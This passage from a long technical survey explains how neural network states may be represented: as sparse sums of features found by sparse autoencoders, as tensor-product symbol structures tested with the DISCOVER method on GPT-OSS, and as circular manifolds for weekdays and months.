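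The number of dimensions needed depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many there are in total. For a million features, with ten active at once and readings accurate to within 0.5, the construction in the proof needs about 22,000 dimensions. For a billion features under the same conditions, it needs about 33,000. For a million features with twenty active at once, it needs about 88,000. Superposition can therefore represent a very large number of features, provided that each input activates only a few of them.

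Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe does not remove the k². The ReLU helped a lot in the toy networks by removing small false readings, but it can't reverse the order of two readings. In the pentagon, the reading for feature 1 is 0.19 when it is present with feature 3, and 0.62 when it is absent and features 2 and 5 are present, so no threshold can separate the two cases correctly.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, argues that the worst case is the wrong standard for a working network. If the directions are random, the disturbances mostly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of k instead of with k. The number of dimensions required then grows as k log m, even with linear reading. For a million features with ten active, the same accuracy and no noise, Vompa's formula gives about 1,500 dimensions if a 1% chance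 of failure is acceptable. Current models are wide enough for that, while 22,000 is well above the 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions of the two models Peng and colleagues studied. But Vompa's guarantee depends on random directions, and a trained network may well have similar directions for features that tend to occur together.

Garg and colleagues also found that the direction that stores a feature can differ from the direction that reads it. Suppose a network stores "cat" and "happy" along two considerably overlapping directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) reads "cat" perfectly, since it gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". In their most extreme construction, each feature's storing and reading directions are almost perpendicular. A steering vector adds a feature along its storing direction, while a probe finds a reading direction, so a mismatch between the two does not show that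 either is wrong. The mismatch has to disappear only if the vectors all have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds a dictionary

The experimenters knew the toy networks' features in advance, but in a real network they have to estimate both the directions and the strengths from activation vectors alone. As Barez and colleagues recount, sparse autoencoders grew out of decades of work on sparse coding, including a 1996 study by the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field, and were being applied to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. The list of directions an autoencoder learns is called a *dictionary*, and its size is the number of directions.

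The version that Peng and colleagues used works in four steps:

1. Subtract a learned constant vector from the activation vector.
2. Multiply the result by an encoder matrix, which gives one raw score for each feature in the dictionary, and replace negative scores with zero.
3. Keep the k largest scores and set the others to zero.
4. Multiply the surviving scores by a decoder matrix, whose columns are the dictionary's directions, and add the constant vector back.

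The output is a reconstruction of the original vector, and training adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared difference between the two vectors. The autoencoder gets no labels for concepts such as tennis or England. It learns its features only by rebuilding millions of different vectors from k directions each. Some features stop responding to any input during training, so a second loss term trains these dead features on the error the others leave. Most of the autoencoders trained on about two billion sampled vectors, including repeats.

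Vompa argues that standard sparse autoencoders have the same limits as any other linear reader, because their encoder reads each feature with a fixed direction. A transformer can in principle work in several rounds, subtracting the features it has already identified before identifying more, so it could use features that overlap too much for the autoencoder to recover. Vompa proposes an autoencoder that also works in rounds. The argument shows that transformers have this capacity, but not that they use it.

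In the method's best-known result, from 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature in a dictionary of about 34 million features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held this feature far above its normal strength, the model mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects. The feature's direction therefore influences what the model writes, though steering the model this way cannot show that its own computation treats the bridge as a unit.

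More recent dictionaries contain equally specific features. In two text models, Peng and colleagues found features for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs, trigonometric half-angle identities and species of milkvetch. Some features are special cases of others. When the feature for hash browns is active, the one for potatoes usually is too, and the same holds for potatoes and food. Peng and colleagues counted 114,762 such pairs of broader and narrower features using this test on a dictionary of 131,072.

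### Dictionaries that disagree

If a network's states are sums of features from one fixed list, two autoencoders trained on those states should find the same features, but they often don't. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features if their random starting weights differ. The transcoders in Shabalin and Piotrowski's study had the same problem.

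The features in a dictionary also depend on its size. One feature in a small dictionary may correspond to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call *feature splitting*. For example, one of Anthropic's smaller dictionaries had a broad feature for San Francisco, while its largest had separate features, with similar directions, for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio. The broader feature may also disappear, or develop unexpected gaps in what it responds to. Peng and colleagues found an example in dictionaries they trained on Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature responds to most words that begin with "a". In a dictionary of 2,048, the feature that best matches "a" still responds to every word that begins with "ah", but to only 24% of those that begin with "ab" and 34% of those that begin with "ap".

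The main objection to the view is that if an autoencoder's list of features depends on an arbitrary seed and a size the researcher chose, the list looks more like a convenient summary than a discovery. Splitting strengthens this objection because there is no obvious size at which it should stop. A researcher could keep dividing a San Francisco feature into landmarks, and landmarks into viewpoints, without ever reaching the network's own features.

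### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues accept that dictionaries vary, but argue that the network may still have a single true list of features, which they call *atoms*. Their first result, the uniqueness theorem, assumes that the equation holds exactly for a list of M atoms, of which at most K are active at once. It also assumes that any 2K of the directions are clearly independent, and that the inputs include every combination of K atoms, with strengths that vary freely.

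Now suppose that someone proposes a rival dictionary that rebuilds every vector exactly and meets the same independence condition for its own size. The theorem has three parts:

- The rival cannot manage with fewer than K active features per input.
- If it has M features and uses at most K at once, it is the same dictionary in a different order.
- If it has fewer than M features, it must use at least 2K of them on some input.

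The second part has a geometric proof. Take two sets of K atoms that share only the tennis atom. The vectors that each set can produce fill a K-dimensional space, and the two spaces meet only along the tennis direction. The rival has to fill each space with K of its own directions, so the spaces filled by its two sets must also meet only along the tennis direction. This is possible only if the two sets share a direction that points that way. The rival therefore contains the tennis direction, and by the same argument it contains the direction of every other atom.

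For the third part, Peng and colleagues compare dictionaries to vocabularies. Somebody who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But describing a tree alone would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of one. A smaller vocabulary makes some descriptions longer, and under the theorem the longest description must become at least twice as long. The theorem does not rule out rival dictionaries that are at least as large as the true one and use more features per input.

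No real autoencoder meets these conditions, because its dictionary is probably too small and its reconstructions are only approximate. The second result, the *recovery principle*, covers this case, assuming that the dictionary reconstructs about as well as any dictionary of its size could and that no atom is active every time some other atom is. If the atoms are ranked from most to least often active, a dictionary of size m will contain a close match for every atom whose frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all the atoms after the m-th. A larger dictionary leaves less in this tail, so it recovers more atoms, starting with the most common. Two dictionaries can therefore differ in many features and still share the most common ones.

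The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atoms falls off with the square of their rank, the number of atoms it covers is proportional to the square root of the dictionary size, m. For a dictionary of 131,072 atoms, that is about 360, multiplied by an unspecified constant. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations, and they think a stronger theorem is possible. The proof also requires the autoencoder to use exactly the right number of active features, which nobody knows for a real network, although the simulations suggest that some error in this number is tolerable.

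Hierarchies need separate treatment because a text about dogs is always also about animals. Peng and colleagues proved a version of the recovery principle for broad features that contain narrower ones, but it determines only when the features are active, not their directions. Suppose "dog" is never active without "animal". One can then subtract some of the animal direction from the dog direction and increase the strength of "animal" to compensate whenever "dog" is active. The sum stays the same, and each feature is active on exactly the same texts as before. The limitation is substantial because many concepts are nested in this way.

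The theory also explains splitting. If a model has one atom for pets in general and narrower atoms for dogs and cats, an autoencoder with room for one feature learns a blend that responds to all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature responds to all pets. With room for three, it can learn each atom separately, and the general pet feature returns. Peng and colleagues call the blends *molecules*. On this account, the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz features have similar directions because both contain an atom for their shared location, and splitting ends when the dictionary is large enough to learn that atom separately.

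### Testing the theory

The theory makes three predictions:

1. Many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both.
3. Sufficiently large dictionaries should contain broad features as well as the narrower ones inside them.

Peng and colleagues tested these on Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. Both are *embedding models*, which turn a whole text into a single vector so that a search engine, for example, can compare texts by meaning. They collected about 90 million vectors from each model and trained dictionaries of nine sizes, doubling from 512 to 131,072. The smallest dictionary allowed 32 active features per input, and the largest allowed 128.

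Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so matching directions are far closer than chance, though not necessarily identical. Each direction could match only one other. The table shows how many directions had a match after retraining with a new seed, and how many had a match in every larger dictionary.

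| Dictionary size | Matched with a new seed (Gemini) | Matched at every larger size (Gemini) | Matched at every larger size (Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) | 259 (50.6%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,841 (69.4%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) | 12,750 (38.9%) |

About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries of 4,096 therefore persisted through all five larger sizes. When Peng and colleagues compared features by when they were active instead of by direction, the figures were 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. These are high for a method with a reputation for instability. The table also shows the reason for that reputation, since nearly half of the directions in the dictionaries of 32,768 had no match when only the seed changed. The share of directions that matched fell as dictionaries grew, but the number that matched rose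 from 470 to 17,856, which fits the idea of a growing core of stable directions with an unstable fringe.

The recovery principle also predicts that the persistent features are the common ones. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 features, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80% to 92% of comparisons, depending on the model and dictionary size. The link was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

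To test the second prediction, the researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text, including one from datasets built on Wikipedia and another from datasets that were not. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of collections. For comparison, they used principal components analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of those directions matched, and the median was 1%.

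Principal components are a weak baseline. Each component depends on the ones before it, so a modest change in the data can alter many of them, and no one proposes them as a network's true features. The largest of the five collections also contains all the texts in the other four, which may have raised some of the figures. The pairs of collections with no datasets in common provide better evidence, and in those pairs the features that were frequent in both collections were again much more likely to match.

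The third test used labelled lists of words, cities and species. For each label, such as words beginning with "a" or cities in Asia, the researchers looked for the single feature that best identified it, and scored that feature on examples they had held back. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries. The lost letter "a" also reappeared in the dictionary of 131,072, where its best feature responded to between 93% and 100% of the words in each of the four groups the researchers examined in detail, including "ab" and "ap".

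However, the loss and return of such features disappeared when the researchers allowed the small dictionaries 128 active features per input, the same as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active features rather than from dictionary size. This helps the atomic theory by making splitting look like a measurement error. But the return of the letter "a" is also not clear evidence about size, since the main experiments increased size and the number of active features together. Persistence held up better under a similar check. When dictionaries of size 4,096 also used 128 active features, 59% of Gemini directions and 64% of Nemotron directions still had matches at every larger size.

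### How far the evidence reaches

Both models tested produce one vector for a whole text and are trained to give similar texts similar vectors, which may favour tidy sums of topics. A language model's residual stream also has to carry information about grammar, position and what to write next, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory there next. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which they might most like to explain, comes from such a model. They predict that Anthropic's autoencoders allowed too few active features, but they did not retrain the autoencoders to check.

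Many features also failed to persist. Under the theory, these may be rare atoms and unfinished molecules, but a critic can argue that they failed to persist because the network has no fixed list of features. Testing these explanations requires predicting in advance which features should be stable, and the theorem can't give a number for this because it leaves a constant unspecified. The account of molecules has a similar weakness, because Peng and colleagues use the features of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms. If those features would split or blend differently in a dictionary of a million features, the molecules would have different components.

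The uniqueness theorem cannot settle the dispute either, because it assumes the disputed claim that the vector is exactly a sum of a few atoms. Peng and colleagues say that the theorem does not prove that atoms exist, and that such a strong conclusion could even be a reason to doubt the hypothesis. They rely instead on the predictions, which did come true, but stable features could have another cause. All the dictionaries came from the same kind of autoencoder, and common subjects such as food and music appear in almost any large collection of text. An autoencoder might find these subjects repeatedly because they are prominent in the data, even if the network stores them in some other form, such as the curved structures that Peng and colleagues try to rebuild from atoms.

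Of the 131,072 features in each model's largest dictionary, about 11,000 were active on nearly the same texts in both models, with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 passed a looser threshold of 0.5. Peng and colleagues suggest that different networks may share a common set of atoms. The overlap of 8% to 21% is far too large to be an accident, but it leaves most of each dictionary without a counterpart. The comparison also considers only when features are active, and none of the three main tests changed a feature's strength to see what the model would do.

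## The view that states are symbol structures encoded in vectors

A sum of feature vectors records which features are present but not how they are arranged. Suppose a network gives "cats" the vector (1, 2), "dogs" (3, 1) and "chase" (0, 1), and represents a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (4, 4), so no later layer could recover who chased whom. Cognitive scientists call the problem of recording which item fills which role the *binding problem*. It arises wherever order matters, as in 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P".

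One proposal is that networks encode symbol structures in their vectors. A symbol structure consists of discrete items, such as words or numbers, in definite positions, such as subject or numerator. A state would have countable parts, as it does on the sum-of-features view, but each part would be an item tied to a position. The item and the position could each involve many neurons.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

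The idea grew out of a criticism of connectionism. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thinking requires a "language of thought", in which mental representations have parts and a grammar, as sentences do. Their evidence included what they called *systematicity*, the fact that anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. This is expected if both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. But if each thought is a single node in a network, a network could have one node without the other.

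Fodor and Pylyshyn thought their argument applied in much the same way whether a node was one unit or a pattern over many. A pattern over a thousand units can still be an unstructured label, so switching from a local to a distributed code does not answer their argument.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that, at a lower level, the brain might be a connectionist network that implements a classical symbol system. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) presents their argument as a dilemma and disputes it. If networks only associate unstructured representations, they cannot explain much of cognition. If they process structured representations, they explain only how the brain implements cognition. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected the premise that connectionists avoid structured representations, because several connectionists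 had already tried to build them.

### Tensor products

Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) described a general way to encode symbol structures in vectors. The work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Earlier networks had mostly used slots, which are separate groups of units for each position in a structure. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had seven groups of input units, one for each letter position in view. Activating the "a" unit in the third group represented an "a" as the third letter. This solves the binding problem but ties each position to one region of the network. Smolensky wanted to distribute the positions as well, so that every unit could help represent every part of a structure.

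In his scheme, each item (the *filler*) and each position (the *role*) has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector. The resulting list of products is their *tensor product*. The vector for the whole structure is the sum of the tensor products for all the bindings.

Let "cats" and "dogs" have the same vectors as before, and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so the table leaves it out.

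| | Vector |
|---|---|
| cats as subject | (1, 1, 2, 2) |
| dogs as object | (3, −3, 1, −1) |
| **Sum: cats chase dogs** | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
| dogs as subject | (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| cats as object | (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| **Sum: dogs chase cats** | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The two sentences now have different vectors, and a simple calculation recovers the words. The first sentence's vector splits into the pairs (4, −2) and (3, 1). Multiplying each pair by the subject vector (1, 1), entry by entry, and adding the two products gives 2 for the first pair and 4 for the second. Dividing both by 2, the squared length of the subject vector, gives (1, 2), which is the vector for "cats". The same steps with the object vector (1, −1) give 6 and 2, which divide to (3, 1), the vector for "dogs".

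The recovery is perfect here because the two role vectors are perpendicular. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives this condition when describing a model with a memory of this kind. Roles that overlap can still allow exact recovery if none is a combination of the others, but then reading out the fillers takes a separate set of vectors, like the probe that picked out "cat" when the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlapped. Smolensky's scheme also allows nesting. The whole of "cats chase dogs" can be the filler for the object of "Anna knows", though this takes another round of multiplication and produces a longer list.

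A tensor product representation is additive across bindings, so changing the object from dogs to mice changes the vector by the same amount whatever the subject is. It is not additive within a binding, since changing cats to dogs adds (2, 2, −1, −1) when the word is the subject and (2, −2, −1, 1) when it is the object. The difference between these, (0, −4, 0, 2), is the interaction term between word and role.

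The scheme needs this interaction to record which word fills which role. If a network only added role vectors to word vectors, "cats chase dogs" would be cats + subject + dogs + object, and "dogs chase cats" would be the same sum in a different order.

One can instead keep plain sums by giving each pairing, such as cats-as-subject, its own feature. The table is compatible with this, since each binding in it is a fixed vector. The two accounts differ in whether the vectors for different pairings are related. For 50,000 words and 100 roles, a network would have to learn 5 million directions if the features were unrelated, but only 50,100 vectors and a way of combining them if it used tensor products.

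Smolensky regarded symbol structures as useful descriptions of the information in a network, but he thought the network processes that information differently from a classical program, by satisfying many soft constraints at once. He thought a network that merely implemented such a program would be just as brittle. He also doubted that the networks of his day could learn to represent language without help. If later ones could, he wrote, researchers would still need this sort of analysis to explain how.

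### Replacing a network's states with an equation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the analysis to networks that had learned their own representations. Smolensky is one of the colleagues. Their method, DISCOVER, starts from a guess about which fillers and roles an input contains. It then approximates the network's vector E with the equation

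E ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where each f is a filler vector, each r is a role vector, and ⊗ is the tensor product. The matrix W mixes the products and changes the length of the list to match the network's, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the fillers, the roles, W and b to bring the equation's results as close as possible to the network's own vectors. The researchers then put the equation's vector in place of the network's and let the network finish the task. They count a success only if the whole output is correct.

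They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. For a recurrent network that reversed lists, they compared several kinds of role. Numbering the letters from the left gave a poor approximation. Numbering them from both ends, so that M in "Q M Z C" is second from the left and third from the right, worked on at least 99.98% of lists in each of ten training runs. Giving every letter the same role, which discards the order, failed. The equation therefore doesn't fit every network with every set of roles.

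Across twelve combinations of four network types and three tasks, roles that numbered each letter's position from both ends gave an average accuracy above 99% in eleven and 97.3% in the other. Roles that recorded each letter's neighbours did worse in every combination, although there were 729 of them and only 21 positional roles, so a larger number of adjustable parameters does not explain the positional roles' success.

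The researchers next studied seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. From each model they took the vector at the full stop that ends a sentence or list, where information about everything before it could accumulate. They trained a separate decoder network to reconstruct the text from that vector alone. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, both with the models' vectors and with the vectors produced by the equation.

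For more complicated sentences, the decoder reconstructed 71% word for word from the vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96% from the equation's vectors, although it had never trained on the equation's vectors. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's vectors have the symbolic structure in a noisy form, and that the equation supplies a clean version. That is plausible, but the equation also has the advantage of being given the correct words and positions by the researchers. What it leaves out may be noise when reconstructing the sentence but still be useful to the language model for something else.

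These symbol structures also reflect less grammar than one might expect. Roles based on word order fitted the vectors for the full stops better than roles based on syntax, even when the researchers trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence.

Like a probe, the decoder could be reading information that the language model ignores, so the researchers ran a larger experiment in which GPT-OSS had to produce the answers. It covered four domains:

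- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- logic, in the form of syllogisms
- computer code, where the model predicted the output of a short Python program
- language, where it turned active sentences into passive ones, past tense into present, and statements into questions

For each task, they replaced the vectors at all 25 layers for every token in the part of the prompt that varied. In the best equation, each token's vector was a record of that token and all the earlier ones. Each role combined the position of a recorded token with the position of the vector that held the record. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "poet" contains "spy" in a role that means "the subject noun, in the record at the object noun".

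GPT-OSS did almost as well with the replacements as with its own vectors. Its normal accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passive sentences and above 96% on the other tasks. The largest average drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

This is evidence about how the model records a problem, not how it solves one. Each entry in the equation's vector is a sum of separate contributions from the tokens, so no entry can equal a + b × c for all values of the three numbers. GPT-OSS must therefore do at least part of the calculation after the replacement, as it writes the answer.

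### Whether the network uses the symbols

A good approximation might show only that the vectors can be described as symbol structures. To demonstrate this problem, McCoy and colleagues built a network whose encoder gave every pairing of letter and position its own random vector, so the vectors for "A in first place" and "A in second place" had nothing in common. DISCOVER still fitted these vectors well, because the matrix W can work as a lookup table with a separate entry for each pairing if the filler and role vectors are long enough.

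They therefore held back some pairings while fitting the equation, such as C in third place, and tested it on inputs that contained them. The networks under study had been trained on these pairings. If fillers and roles combine systematically, an equation fitted to C in other places and to other fillers in third place can predict the new pairing. The equation failed completely on the network with random vectors and succeeded on one with a real tensor product.

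Most of the trained networks passed. In the three language models used to tune the method, accuracy was 86% to 90% for full stops after inputs with five unseen pairings. Guessing how to match the five words to the five places would be right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was zero without an extra penalty that discouraged long filler and role vectors, and so discouraged lookup tables.

For GPT-OSS, the tuning examples had two unseen pairings, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was 94% on syllogisms and 100%, after rounding, on code and the three language tasks, but only 43% on arithmetic. GPT-OSS may represent "3 as the second number" as a separate item with no systematic relation to 3 in other places, even though the equation could replace its arithmetic vectors with little loss.

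To show that networks use the structure, McCoy and colleagues changed one part of it at a time. For example, in the sentence "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", they can subtract the vector for "clever" as an adjective of the subject and add the vector for "clever" as an adjective of the object. GPT-OSS then behaves as if the input were "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". The edit changes every number in the affected vectors, and it has to cover all the tokens that carry a record of the word.

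When GPT-OSS was converting sentences to the present tense, moving an adjective in this way worked in 98% of trials. Moving a relative clause, which also required one verb in the output to change from singular to plural, worked in 96%, and moving a prepositional phrase worked in 89%. In arithmetic, when the researchers changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, the model's answer went from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 98% of the time. The average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90%.

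The researchers also checked whether the edits merely moved words along the line. Consider these two sentences:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts it from the fifth position to the eighth, but the grammatical roles differ. In the clearest comparison, each edit always worked on the type of sentence it was meant for and never on the other type. In the least clear comparison, the edit meant for the other type still worked 39% of the time in one direction and 61% in the other, so word order probably matters there too.

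The edits add to the evidence because the equation does not fit the network's vectors exactly. If it did, the edited vector would be exactly the network's vector for the new sentence, so the edits would have to work and would only demonstrate the good fit again. An edit leaves in place the remainder, which is the difference between the network's vector and the equation's, along with any information it contains about the original sentence. The edits usually worked anyway, so any binding information in the remainder is seldom strong enough to prevent the change.

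A defender of classical symbols could still object that a tensor product contains no symbols. The written sentence "cats chase dogs" contains the word "cats", but no part of the vector (4, −2, 3, 1) is "cats". If a symbol has to occupy its own place, this objection is correct and the edits do not answer it. Many of the bindings in GPT-OSS still qualify as symbols under the weaker requirement that one can change a symbol separately, with the right effect on behaviour.

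The choice of roles leaves more room for doubt. McCoy and colleagues wrote a program for each task that assigned a role to every token. In arithmetic, a number's role includes its position, whether it is negative, and which operators have come before it. The code task has 3,771 roles. The equation therefore starts from an input that people have already analysed, and GPT-OSS may not use all of that analysis. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that some tensor product fits the model closely, not that they have found the simplest one.

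### Poor fits and other kinds of binding

The small networks fitted less well when they learned to sort letters into alphabetical order. The input's order doesn't matter for this task, and an equation with a single role for all letters worked reasonably well. This is what we would expect if networks learn to record structure only when they need it. But even with the best roles tested, average accuracy was 93.5% for recurrent networks and 87.1% for standard transformers. These networks may have only a rough version of the structure, or the researchers may not have tried the right roles.

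We also can't tell from a close fit which method of binding a network uses. Since the early 1990s, researchers have proposed several alternatives to the full tensor product. Holographic reduced representations, for example, add the products together in groups, so that a binding is no longer than the vectors it combines. All the major schemes of this type are special cases of DISCOVER's equation, so the equation would fit a network that used any of them. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they are defending two features that the schemes share, multiplication within a binding and addition across bindings.

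Slots like NETtalk's are a more serious alternative. A transformer already keeps a separate vector for each token, so it could bind a word to its place by storing the word in that place's vector. In the small standard transformers, one binding per vector was enough. When the researchers edited only the vector of the word they wanted to change in GPT-OSS, replacing one word with another worked almost as well as before, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. The model therefore seems to keep a word's identity mostly in one place, as a slot would, and to spread information about structure over many tokens. The equation with one binding per token also did worse than the best equation in all six tasks.

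The states could still be pure sums with a feature for every pairing where the test with unseen pairings failed, as in arithmetic. Where the test succeeded, listing the pairings as separate directions is still possible but leaves out the relations between them. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, make a similar point about directions in language models and designed probes to look for the structure they share. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), which McCoy co-wrote, argues that the linear representation hypothesis is too limited to capture the full structure of a network's states.

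McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are close to being symbol systems but not quite there, a position Smolensky had defended in 1988. They cite the failed edits and the decoder's better performance with the equation's vectors. Their findings partly meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirements, since the states have parts whose arrangement affects behaviour. But classical symbols were supposed to guarantee systematic abilities, and the symbol-like structures in networks don't. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks trained to work out the meanings of sentences often failed on familiar words in new positions. A network trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object.

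McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic vectors only for combinations that occur in training. The test with unseen pairings can't rule this out, because it withheld the pairings from the equation but not from the networks.

Short conventional programs could do all the tasks in the study perfectly. Much of ordinary language depends on shades of meaning and likelihood, which networks have handled better than symbolic programs, and the study did not test whether the equation works there. Smolensky's tensor product scheme allows fillers to vary continuously, and in later work he and others have used blends in which several partly active symbols share a role, but DISCOVER has so far used only discrete lists of fillers and roles. Even items that are discrete in the input may have vectors that form a shape. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a transformer trained on multiplication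 whose vectors for digits look like separate directions but, on closer inspection, form a pentagonal prism.

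## The view that states are positions on continuous shapes

Giving each feature its own direction suits a property that is either absent or present to some degree, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. It suits dates less well, because one date is not a stronger version of another, and 31 December is next to 1 January. Some researchers therefore think that networks represent such properties by position on a *manifold*, a continuous curve or surface in activation space. On this view, the vector for a date lies on a loop, and its position on the loop gives the day of the year.

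Most of these researchers still think that a state is a sum of features. In the version that Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) set out in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, each feature that is present still contributes a strength multiplied by a vector, but the vector's direction can vary within a small subspace belonging to that feature. The states for a sentence about a red car and one about an orange car would both include a colour contribution of the same strength, but in slightly different directions. If each feature's direction were fixed, this would be the ordinary sum of features.

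### A test for features that cannot be split

Any flat loop can be described with two directions, one for horizontal position and one for vertical, so showing that a loop is one feature and not two requires an argument. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a test in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into smaller features that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or never occur together, as with dog breeds if a text mentions only one at a time.

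Suppose a network places the four seasons, all equally common, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). These coordinates are not independent, because the second must be 0 whenever the first is 1. But rotating the square by 45 degrees puts its corners at (±0.71, ±0.71), with every combination of signs, so knowing one coordinate no longer helps predict the other. The square is therefore reducible to two independent features. Seven equally common weekdays at the corners of a heptagon are not reducible in this way, because independent coordinates would put the points on a rectangular grid, and seven points can fill a grid only if they all lie in a line.

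Real activation vectors are scattered, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with two scores. The first measures how much each coordinate reveals about the other, at the rotation where this is smallest. The second is the largest share of the vectors that fits into a narrow straight band. A high share suggests a set of features that do not occur together. For example, the vectors for most dogs fall in such a band because their value along the direction for poodles is zero. A perfect heptagon does only moderately well on the second score, where lower is better, because a line through two corners includes two sevenths of the vectors. A continuous circle would do somewhat better.

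To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time. They expected a loop to show up as a group because training penalizes an autoencoder for each active direction, and learning many similar directions around the loop avoids keeping two coordinates active all the time. In GPT-2 small, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles in the right order. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on the two scores combined. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for weekdays and months. The researchers found few other shapes that anyone could interpret, and they did not know whether their method had missed some or there were few to find.

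### Two days after Monday

A circle is a convenient shape for calendar arithmetic. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each following day is a seventh of a turn (51.4 degrees) further round, then "two days later" is a turn of 102.9 degrees from any starting day. This turn takes Monday to (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday, and takes Saturday from 257.1 degrees to 360 degrees, which is Monday again. If the days were on a straight line, the network would need an extra step to turn day 8 back into day 1.

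No fixed vector can do the work of this rotation. Going from Monday to Wednesday changes the coordinates by (−1.22, 0.97), while going from Thursday to Saturday changes them by (0.68, −1.41). The rule for the new horizontal coordinate is

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

where a is the angle of the day and b is the angle of the turn. Each term multiplies something about the day by something about the number of days, so the two inputs interact, and adding their separate contributions would give the wrong answer.

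Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday problems correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar problems about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 got only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems right, although it has the circles too, so a network can have them without being able to do the arithmetic.

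The researchers then tested whether the two larger models use the circle. They trained a probe to find it in the residual stream at the word for the day, then moved the vector's position on the circle to another day. They set the rest of the vector to its average over all the prompts, which removed any other record of the original day. In the early layers, this edit shifted the model's answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt that named that day. When they moved the vector to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mostly on the angle.

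The circle from the autoencoder in layer 8 of Mistral worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the vectors, and it transferred better to layer 6. When Engels and colleagues applied both circles there, the autoencoder's circle raised the new answer's logit above the old one's by an average of 2.32, while the fitted circle had no effect. This is a good sign that the circle belongs to the model and is not just a product of the fit.

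The evidence so far is also consistent with seven separate points arranged in a circle. To test whether Mistral represents positions between them, Engels and colleagues gave it phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The vectors for early Monday lay closer to Sunday and those for late Monday lay closer to Tuesday. The other days followed the same pattern.

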